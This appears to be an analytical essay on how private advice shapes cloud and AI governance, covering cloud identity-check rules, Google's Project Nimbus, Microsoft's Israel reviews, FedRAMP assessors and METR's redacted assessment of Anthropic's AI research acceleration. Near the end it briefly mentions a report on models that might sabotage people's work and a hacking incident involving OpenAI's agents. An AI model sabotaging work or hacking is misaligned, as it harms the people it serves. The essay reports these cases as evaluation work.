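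The estimate also covers everything the customer did, including failed experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that a project uses two to four times as much computing in total as its final training run. In the example, the finished model might therefore account for only 1.6 to 3.1 × 10^25 operations. The customer may also have trained several smaller models, or used some of the chips to run a model it already had. A provider can rule out a very large training run from billing records alone, but it needs other information to confirm one.

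### The cloud companies' case against the rule

In September 2023, a month before Egan and Heim's paper, the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee advised the president against KYC for the cloud. The members of this official committee of industry executives then included representatives of Microsoft, Comcast and the security company Palo Alto Networks. Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, and Hock Tan, the chief executive of Broadcom, wrote its report. The Record reported that Amazon's head of public policy for cybersecurity gave them significant help.

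The committee argued that KYC would do "more harm than good". Hackers working for foreign governments would evade it with false identities, which would enlarge the market for identity fraud. Honest customers would lose privacy, and some would move to Chinese providers. The rule might also annoy US allies, and the cost and legal risk might discourage small companies from investigating abuse of their networks. The committee preferred a working group of security agencies and companies, and a task force to guide providers on better security.

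Amazon had a financial interest in the outcome, since experts expected the administrative costs to reach billions of dollars. A company spokesperson pointed out that Schmidt had written the report as a member of the committee, and said the members had approved its recommendations unanimously. But the committee was set up to collect industry's advice and most members worked for companies, so its recommendations were likely to reflect industry's view.

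The advice was public, however, so critics could answer it at once. The day after Schmidt presented the report, a senior official told The Record that in most industries "responsible companies understand who their customers are". Mark Montgomery, who had directed an influential congressional commission on cybersecurity, called the report disappointing. Michael Daniel, a former Obama administration official, accepted the security concern but asked whether there were cheaper ways to find fraudulent accounts without storing as much personal information.

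The committee's argument about evasion is strong for ordinary hacking, because someone who needs one small server for a week can use a stolen credit card and then abandon the account. It is much weaker for AI training, because a customer who wants thousands of connected chips for months has to spend millions of dollars and usually has to speak to a salesperson. Such a customer could hide behind a shell company, but a provider can investigate a few dozen large buyers far more closely than it could investigate every account.

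This distinction may also explain Microsoft's position. The company had publicly called for KYC for powerful AI, yet it had a representative on a committee that criticised KYC for the cloud. According to Amazon, the committee approved its report's recommendations unanimously. A rule for a few AI developers would cost Microsoft little compared with a rule for all foreign customers, which would also apply to people with no connection to AI.

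### Privacy and constitutional objections

Egan and Heim say of privacy that the provider would not need to read anyone's code or data. That is true of the computing, but the identity checks they suggest could include owners' home addresses, dates of birth and identification numbers, which a thief could steal from the provider. Their threshold would limit the harm because it would apply the checks to few people. Commerce's proposal had no such limit for identity checks. It was about foreign customers, but a provider can't know who is foreign without asking everybody, so Americans would have to identify themselves too.

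Identity checks create a problem for anonymous speech, because people who run websites anonymously often have to rent servers. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected a woman's right to hand out unsigned leaflets. The government could reply that the provider would keep the customer's name on file and readers would never see it, but this would not reassure a writer who mainly fears the government.

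The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, is probably a smaller obstacle. The Supreme Court upheld record-keeping duties for banks in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a law that forced hotels to show police their guest lists on demand, because hotels had no chance to challenge a demand before complying. A cloud rule would therefore be legally safer if providers kept the records and released them only in response to a proper legal request. Heim and colleagues recommend this in many cases, and Commerce's draft describes the records as a way to help with law enforcement requests. Automatic reports on AI training would go further, though they would mostly concern companies' use of equipment rather than private correspondence.

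### From customers' names to Chinese access

Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version of the 2024 rule. When Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, he removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training but left in place his own 2021 order, which was the basis for the identity checks.

By then, the US government was less concerned about hackers renting servers than about Chinese companies renting chips that they could not legally import. Export law left a gap for such rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control agency, had decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

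In May 2025, BIS announced that it would stop enforcing the AI diffusion rule, Biden's worldwide licensing system for chips. According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, BIS also warned that a cloud provider might need a licence if it knew that a customer headquartered in China was training AI for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Providers otherwise had a great deal of freedom, and the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that no US export control would restrict renting computing infrastructure once the diffusion rule was formally gone.

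Identity checks returned in January 2026 as a condition of certain chip exports to China. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) required recipients, among other things, to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. Around the same time, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of chips, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

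In June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced a less strict bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*). Gottheimer said that adversaries should not be able to avoid export controls "by simply renting what they can't buy".

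BIS went much further in November 2026 with a rule that requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation.

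An H100-class chip performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which counts as 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 such chips. At 40% utilisation, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the new rule covers much smaller customers than the AI training reporting requirement in Order 14110 does. It is also easier to apply because it is based on the capacity available to a customer, which can be determined without estimating utilisation.

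The rule makes some form of know-your-customer (KYC) check unavoidable, though it does not list specific identity documents. A data centre can't tell whether a customer has a Chinese parent company without investigating who owns it. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the rule calls for "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership.

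The procedure was less open than in 2024. BIS issued the text without a public draft, as an interim final rule that took effect on publication on 19 November. People can still comment until 19 January 2027.

### Whose idea was it?

Egan and Heim's paper, Order 14110 and Commerce's proposal appeared within about 14 weeks of one another, and all involved KYC, cloud providers and large AI models. Comparing them with the 2021 order makes it much less likely that the paper led to the proposed rule than it would seem from their timing and subject alone.

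| | Order 13984 (January 2021) | Egan and Heim (October 2023) | Proposed rule (January 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Foreign | US and foreign, above a threshold | Foreign |
| Reason for an identity check | Opening or holding an account | Approaching the AI training threshold | Opening or holding an account |
| Reports to government about AI | None | Customers who fit a high-risk profile | Foreign customers who train large models |
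| Main purpose | To stop malicious cyber activity | To enforce export controls and make AI safer | To stop malicious cyber activity, including with AI |

The identity checks in the proposed rule clearly came from the 2021 order, which the rule cites. Only the reports on AI training were new, and those came from Order 14110. It is uncertain who added them to that order.

The paper itself can hardly have been the cause. Its references include a web page that Egan and Heim consulted on 18 October 2023, so they finished it at most 12 days before Biden signed an order that must have taken months to write. They could have influenced officials earlier, through drafts or conversations, and Heim had written about Chinese companies evading chip controls that June. But others had too, and in September RAND's Jeff Alstott publicly recommended checking who was running very large computations. The idea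 could also have come from RAND's private drafts for section 4 of the order, or from officials who already had to write a KYC rule and were now worried about AI.

Egan and Heim credit Microsoft and other AI researchers with the idea, and they discuss the 2021 order and the 2023 strategy. Their most distinctive suggestion was to combine the existing policy with theirs, using light checks for everyone and thorough ones for the largest AI customers. Commerce's proposal had a similar structure, with identity checks for all foreign customers and extra reports for large AI training. This similarity is the best evidence that the researchers had some influence, but it is weak, because adding an AI requirement to a rule already in preparation is an obvious step.

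The differences between the proposal and the rules make it harder to attribute the rules to the research. Commerce left out US customers, and Heim and colleagues were still recommending their inclusion in 2024. The November 2026 rule departs even further from the original advice. Egan and Heim did not want to extend export restrictions on cloud access beyond organisations on the Entity List until KYC had revealed where the risks were. BIS instead required licences for data centres serving any company headquartered in China above a fairly low threshold. A research group that listed this rule as a success for its work on cloud oversight would be claiming credit for a policy its researchers had advised against.

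Cloud companies would face the same difficulty if they claimed to have stopped the 2024 proposal. They opposed it, and no final version seems to have followed, but a new president with different priorities took office in the meantime.

A final rule would have helped settle some of this, because US agencies must respond to significant comments when they finish a rule. Commerce would have had to explain which objections it accepted and why. The public record of this policy stops just before that stage, which would have been the most useful one for tracing influence.

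BIS (2026) announced that the 2026 rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Agencies do not often say that somebody else wrote their rules. The announcement names no individuals and does not indicate whether anyone outside the government supplied advice or draft text.

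## Advice to a cloud provider: Google and the Project Nimbus contract

Cloud companies opposed identity checks largely in public, but the advice they take about their own customers is usually confidential, and outsiders know of very few examples. One is from January 2021, when Google was bidding for Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military. Google asked Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a non-profit consultancy and its main adviser on human rights, to assess the deal. BSR advised Google to keep its AI tools away from the military. Google and Amazon won the contract about three months later, and Google made the tools available anyway.

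The advice stayed secret for almost four years, until The New York Times revealed it in December 2024 in a story that Deccan Herald also ran as *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* added details in 2025. Reporters at The Times and The Intercept had read internal Google documents that summarised BSR's recommendations. BSR's own report is not public, so the public knows its advice only through press accounts of those documents. BSR did not respond when The Intercept asked for comment.

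BSR had to predict how a government would use services it had not yet bought, and judge which of those uses would be wrong. In technical AI research, by contrast, a researcher or a rival can repeat a test of whether an AI model can help with a cyberattack. The case therefore can't show whether private technical advice tends to be accurate. But BSR was in much the same position as a think tank advising a cloud company on misuse. Its client chose the question, knew the contract far better than BSR did and decided who could read the answer, so the case can show what happens to private advice when following it might cost the client a large sale.

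### What BSR recommended

Google's lawyers, policy staff and consultants warned executives that Nimbus would include "sensitive customers" such as the Ministry of Defense and Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency. These customers might use Google's services in ways linked to human rights violations, including in the West Bank. According to the New York Times story, BSR made three recommendations.

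| BSR's recommendation | What reporters found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold AI and machine learning tools from the military and other sensitive customers | Google offered its full range of AI tools to Israeli state customers, including the Ministry of Defense | Rejected |
| Check that customers use the services as intended | Google expected "very limited visibility" into how they would use them | Cannot be determined |
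| Write Google's AI principles into the contract | The Israeli government did not add them | Rejected, apparently by the customer |

The first recommendation had precedent, because Google had withheld AI from sensitive customers in other countries. In Israel it would have affected the largest customer, the Ministry of Defense. Google expected $525 million from the ministry between 2021 and 2028, about 42% of the $1.26 billion it expected from the whole contract. The reporting doesn't show how much of that money depended on AI. Google also hoped that a data centre in Israel would attract banks and other private companies, and one internal estimate put the possible revenue at $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027.

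The terms of the tender may have made the recommendation impossible to follow. Google's staff wrote that the company could not restrict which services the government moved to the cloud, and The Intercept found it unclear how Google could have followed BSR's advice under those terms. It could have done so by withdrawing from the bidding. The reporting doesn't show whether BSR suggested this, or whether Google ever asked Israel to accept a contract that excluded AI for the military.

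The two outlets also describe the advice slightly differently. In the New York Times story, it covers the military "and other sensitive customers", which would presumably include Shin Bet. The Intercept mentions only the military in its detailed account, though its opening paragraphs refer to withholding the tools from Israel as a whole. BSR's report would show which description is accurate.

Google's AI principles date from 2018, when employees protested against a Pentagon project to identify people in drone videos. In 2021 the principles ruled out weapons, surveillance and violations of human rights. Google seems to have asked for them to be included in the contract, because the New York Times story reports that the company "did not get everything it asked for" just before noting that they were left out. If so, Google accepted BSR's advice but signed the contract even though its customer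 had not agreed to include the principles.

Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles in February 2025. Those bans would still have applied to Nimbus if the contract had copied the 2021 wording, but not if it had only required Israel to follow whatever principles Google had at the time. It is not known whether BSR considered this difference, but the value of a recommendation depends on such details.

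The advice to check how customers used the services is the hardest to trace. Google told the New York Times that it follows "a consistent process for reviewing and entering these contracts", but this describes only checks before signing. Secrecy would be an unusual obstacle to later checks. The internal documents describe a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information from the government that they could not share with the rest of Google. The employees best placed to notice misuse might therefore be unable to tell the colleagues responsible for preventing it.

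In September 2024, the digital rights group EFF (2024) wrote to Google to ask what checks the company had made before signing the contract and what it had done since reports of abuse appeared. About a year later, EFF reported that neither Google nor Amazon had given a substantive answer, and that Amazon had not acknowledged its request.

Google says it follows the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary standard. Under these principles, a company should assess its effects on human rights, act on what it finds, track the results and explain its response. Google made an assessment by hiring BSR, but there is little public evidence that it took the other steps.

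The kind of use that BSR worried about is still in the news. In November 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* relayed a Guardian report, based on leaked documents and military sources, that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024. The allegation concerns Amazon rather than Google, and it is not publicly known whether Amazon took outside advice before signing.

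### What the contract allows

Google has publicly described Nimbus in nearly the same words for years. It says Israeli ministries use its ordinary commercial cloud and agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. It also says the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". In a May 2024 statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a spokesperson added that Google would not build AI for weapons or mass surveillance.

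According to the internal documents, Nimbus covers unclassified work for the Ministry of Defense and Shin Bet, while a separate contract, code-named Natrolite, covers classified work. Google did not respond when The Intercept asked about its part in Natrolite. Its statement about Nimbus may be literally true, but readers would not guess from it that Google expected the Ministry of Defense to be its largest source of revenue from the deal.

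Reporters disagree about whether Google could stop a customer from misusing its services. According to the New York Times story in Deccan Herald, the Israeli government recognised Google's right to suspend customers who broke its terms of service or acceptable use policy. The same month, The Intercept (2024) cited contract documents and a company email as evidence that an "adjusted" policy, which Google and Israel drafted together, applies to Nimbus instead of Google's general terms. Israel's finance ministry later confirmed that the amended terms are confidential.

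In October 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian reported on leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry, including a final version of the contract. According to +972, the contract bars Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even when that use breaks their terms of service.

These accounts could describe different stages of the negotiations. Google may also have a right to suspend service but hardly ever be able to use it. Its staff judged the risk that Israel would break the acceptable use policy "relatively low", because they thought the policy mainly covered harmful content such as computer viruses. They also wrote that any conflict between Google's terms and the government's requirements would be settled in the government's favour. A final contract is better evidence than a summary for executives, but the public has mostly seen descriptions and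 short quotations of both.

The campaign group No Tech for Apartheid accuses Google of lying about its terms of service, and quotes a clause under which there are "no restrictions" on the systems and information that Israeli clients may move to the cloud. This short quotation can mislead, because the clause only covers what customers may store and run there. What they may do with it afterwards depends on parts of the contract that the group does not quote alongside it.

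If the New York Times story is right, Google obtained a weaker version of the protection BSR wanted, because the acceptable use policy forbids customers from undermining other people's legal rights. If The Guardian and its partners are right, Google obtained almost no protection. Israel can also extend the contract for up to 23 years, and Google has little power to leave.

Google had a good reason to keep BSR's advice private in January 2021. Publishing it during the tender would have shown rival bidders how Google saw the deal and shown Israel what Google might concede. Most of that reason no longer applied once Google had signed the contract. In April 2024, employees who thought the contract might contribute to harm in Gaza held sit-ins at two Google offices. Police arrested nine of them, and Google eventually fired about 50 workers over the protests. The protesters could not have known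 that Google's own consultants had raised similar concerns three years earlier.

In 2025 some shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, proposed an independent audit of how Google checks whether customers use its products to violate human rights. The board opposed the audit, citing the company's existing oversight. That oversight had already produced at least one set of recommendations that Google did not carry out, which newspaper readers knew only because someone had leaked the recommendations.

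### Microsoft's reviews in 2025

BSR assessed a customer before its client signed the contract, while Microsoft investigated a customer it already had. In May, Microsoft (2025) reported that the first of its two reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people, or had broken the company's terms. That review drew on company documents and interviews with dozens of employees.

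According to the announcement, the reviewers could not examine software that customers run on their own machines, or the Israeli defence ministry's work on a government cloud supplied by other companies, because Microsoft cannot see either. Nimbus is such a cloud, so a full answer would have needed Google's and Amazon's records as well.

The second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling, followed The Guardian's August report on stored phone calls and produced results in six weeks. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. From financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, the investigators had learned how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services.

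Four months earlier, Microsoft had reached the opposite practical conclusion about the same customer. This was partly because the May review concentrated on whether anyone had used the technology to target or harm people, while the August review concerned stored phone calls. But Microsoft had also said in May that it had found no breach of its terms, which prohibit mass surveillance. Its conclusion probably changed because The Guardian told the investigators where to look. Smith thanked the newspaper and acknowledged that its sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. Even an honest paid reviewer can miss the main problem if all the evidence comes from the client.

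Microsoft had promised to publish Covington's factual findings, but its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* covers them in a few sentences and adds little to what Smith had already announced. Covington's report remains private. After finishing its factual work, Covington also suggested improvements to the company's procedures, at Microsoft's request.

The summary lists five areas of change. Microsoft is revising the checks it makes before signing contracts related to national security, and reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. It plans to review its policies periodically as circumstances change, and to give employees clearer guidance on acceptable use. It has also opened a channel for them to report concerns, anonymously if they wish, about how customers use its technology. Most of the other changes were still in progress when Microsoft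 published the summary.

Microsoft says it is following Covington's suggestions "as well as other ideas we have developed", without separating the two, so outsiders can't tell which changes Covington proposed, how strongly it worded them or whether Microsoft softened any. Still, Microsoft has disclosed more than Google. It named the main reviewer, confirmed some of the allegations against an important customer and committed to changes that journalists and employees can ask about later.

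EFF called the decision to disable the services a positive step. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other rights groups wrote privately to Microsoft about what it should do next, then published the letter in October. BSR and Covington, as paid advisers, were probably not free to publish their advice on their own initiative.

Cutting off a customer may not stop what the customer was doing. According to press reports that Microsoft mentions in its summary, the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud.

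### Independence when the client pays

BSR and Covington both seem to have told their clients things they didn't want to hear. BSR advised Google not to sell AI to the customer it expected to bring in the most money, and Covington found support for allegations against a Microsoft customer. This is encouraging, but people rarely leak advice that approved a deal, so favorable reviews may be common but remain private.

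In both cases, payment affected what happened to the advice more than what the adviser wrote. The client decided who read the advice, how much to publish and whether to act on it. When Google defended Nimbus in public, BSR could not easily have objected without revealing a client's confidential business. BSR was also Google's regular consultant on human rights, so objecting could have lost it future work.

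The law can give companies another reason for secrecy. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that a court judging Google's liability would ask whether the company "knew or should have known" that its software was helping people commit atrocities. A consultant's written warning could help prove that Google knew. A cautious company might therefore ask for oral advice, or have lawyers direct the work, since US courts often protect legal advice from disclosure. Microsoft describes both of its internal reviews as "attorney-directed".

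The best evidence about client-paid review comes from a different subject, the security of cloud services that the US government buys. The federal programme FedRAMP authorises these services, relying partly on outside assessors that it accredits but that the cloud companies choose and pay. In March 2026, ProPublica published an investigation of how FedRAMP handled GCC High, a Microsoft service for sensitive government data. The reporters used internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

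According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, two of Microsoft's assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, told the programme privately in 2020 that getting enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment was "difficult to impossible". FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share criticism privately if they were unwilling to raise it with their clients or put it in their official reports. This arrangement exposed problems, but it also meant FedRAMP did not expect the official reports to be candid. In terms of Farrell and Gibbons's model, the assessors had two audiences and gave them different messages.

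Kratos disputes this account. It stands by its official assessment, says it would never approve a product it could not fully examine, and does not regard its talks with FedRAMP as a back channel. Microsoft says it knew of no such channel and cooperated with its assessors. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which could have ended with Kratos losing its accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its staff more training.

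Microsoft also used the paid assessment to argue against further scrutiny. FedRAMP had asked the company for years to show how GCC High encrypted data as it moved between servers, and ended the review in October 2023 because it still could not tell. At a meeting that December, John Bergin, representing Microsoft, argued that FedRAMP should accept what the assessor and the Justice Department had already concluded. He told ProPublica that a regulator that approves auditors and then rejects their answers should take that up with the auditors. He had a point about the design of the system, but his argument depends on the auditors having seen everything they needed.

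A new FedRAMP team examined the service in 2024 and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised it that December, largely because many agencies were already using it, but attached a warning about unknown risks. Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation and that its authorised products meet federal requirements.

The case for letting companies pay is stronger than this episode suggests. It seems fair that the company hoping to make the sale should bear the cost. The government would struggle to do the work itself, since FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million. A company is also more likely to open its files to a firm it has hired, and it can fix a problem before anyone exploits it. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, told ProPublica that the system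 creates no "inherent conflict of interest" for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual standards. In its view, an assessor who can't get information should record this as a formal finding.

Public reviewers have conflicts of interest too. The Justice Department had already adopted GCC High when it pressed FedRAMP to approve the product, and a refusal would have embarrassed the officials responsible. Melinda Rogers, who had decided to adopt it, joined Microsoft in 2025. Microsoft says her hiring had "absolutely no connection" with the decisions about GCC High.

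A single assignment also puts less pressure on an adviser than a long relationship does. Microsoft told ProPublica, for an earlier story, that it had enlisted Kratos both to guide it through its initial federal authorisations and to carry out annual assessments after it won contracts. An assessor with both roles has a lot to lose by being difficult. Renee Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, applies this lesson to AI services, which federal agencies are adopting quickly.

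FedRAMP could at least see the official assessment, question the assessor and threaten its accreditation. Nobody outside Google is known to have had any of these powers over BSR's review. A client that pays for a review could still provide some of this oversight by contract. For instance, Google could have agreed before the work began that BSR would publish its recommendations, without commercial details, once the tender was over, and that BSR could correct any public statement that misdescribed them. Such terms seem to be rare, perhaps because a consultant that insisted on them might lose some clients.

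## Public findings from confidential evidence: METR's assessment of Anthropic

The AI developer Anthropic accepted terms like these in 2026. It let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) examine the company's internal records and publish its conclusions, on condition that Anthropic could first remove confidential details. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most advanced AI models, published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

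Unlike with the usual confidential memo, the public can find out that the assessment exists, who wrote it and what it concluded, but Anthropic has kept most of the important evidence private. Nearly all the public facts about the work come from METR, though Anthropic has since confirmed the main ones.

### What METR saw

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a website that covers AI, METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the company's own use of AI. Mowshowitz's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which also includes Anthropic's forecasts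 for a future model.

Some of the scores were for models that Anthropic had not released. METR also learned when such models became available to most of the company's employees. These dates matter because a model can help build its successor before outsiders know it exists, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR received more than it had expected.

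Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding, but it already knew its own figures and may have preferred to keep them private. The public knows about the cancelled check only because METR reported it.

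### How METR arrived at "around twice"

METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI in the research. To answer the first question, it relied partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI. The index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025.

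| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate | Months of earlier progress made in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 18 to 34 |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times | 17 |
| METR's overall judgement | Around 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it | 24, though 16 or 36 would not surprise it |

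The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, and the one with the lowest estimate shows hardly any acceleration. METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when other developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

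The benchmarks alone are therefore fairly good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that its pace doubled. METR's confidence in the doubling also rests on evidence it could not publish. Its estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where a computer can grade the result. The estimate may not hold for open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to run next.

On the second question, METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the rate of progress has doubled, AI would account for 80% of the increase, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate.

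METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Even if the employees were right, the company would not progress 12 times faster. Suppose a project takes ten days, half staff work and half waiting for computers. Making the staff 12 times faster cuts the total to about 5.4 days, so the project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

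METR disclosed that most of its team accepted the final estimate but some did not. The National Academy of Sciences panels that Hilgartner studied kept such disagreements private. Disclosing them is especially useful here because readers who can't see the evidence can at least learn that people who saw it drew different conclusions.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic alone decided what to redact and could remove anything not already public. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its main conclusions about risk.

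METR's report includes a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss. The omitted evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better results from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some of it was hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

The public may lose most from not seeing the evidence on bottlenecks. The Associated Press reported that METR found nothing, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding back Anthropic's progress (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). If that is right, the acceleration could continue or grow. Policymakers need to know this more than last year's rate, but outsiders can hardly examine the evidence for it.

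Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, conceded on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason. This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and publishing methods that make AI research faster would have the opposite effect.

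But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves. METR is better placed to judge, but it reported Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it. METR (2025) had earlier been more supportive of Anthropic's redactions to its own 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, finding them "justified on balance".

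Redactions on this scale were new for METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report points out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic had the right to block its publication in October. Anthropic removed nothing and asked only for small changes. That review was based solely on the internal version of one Anthropic report, whereas the November assessment drew on data from across the company's research. The closer access in November probably gave METR better evidence, but it probably also gave Anthropic more reason to keep that evidence private.

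### The August report and the threshold

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Press coverage, such as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), repeated this. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of a speedup of just under two times. It said this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

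From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible because 1.97 is less than 2 and the company suspected its estimate was too high. But a reader could easily have taken the sentence to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

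This finding appears in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out on the same day as the assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-assisted research. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read her colleagues' assessment alongside Anthropic's safety policy, went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

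### What a reader can check

| Finding | Main evidence | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores rose about 1.9 times as fast | AECI scores, including those of unreleased models | Compare METR's chart with public models, but not test the unreleased ones |
| Progress on well-specified tasks roughly doubled | Benchmarks and largely redacted internal evidence | Partly check the benchmarks and otherwise trust METR |
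| AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | Interviews, internal data and METR's own judgement | Assess the reasoning, but not most of the data |
| More training compute was not the cause | Anthropic's internal records | Trust METR and the records |
| The public August report understated the acceleration | The public and private versions of the report | Read the public version and METR's account of the private one |

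The unreleased models matter to the first finding. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one sudden jump and otherwise kept to its old pace. That argument fails once METR's chart adds the internal models. Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce the evidence that best distinguishes a lasting acceleration from a single jump.

In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, written on the company's behalf to a committee of the British parliament, White (2026) says that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. This agreement lends the conclusions some support, because Anthropic knows the evidence better than anyone, but it doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when METR published, and investors might welcome the news that its products were improving twice as fast.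 An admission that the August report had been misleading would be stronger evidence, because it would have been against the company's interests.

Six weeks before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) proposed a standard for such work in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Writing in a personal capacity, she accepted that outside scientists must generally trust evaluators not to lie. But she argued that, as far as possible, they should be able to read the evidence and reach their own view on hard scientific questions, rather than having to trust the evaluator's judgement. She thought METR had come close to this in its August investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents, though it did not publish its prompts or code.

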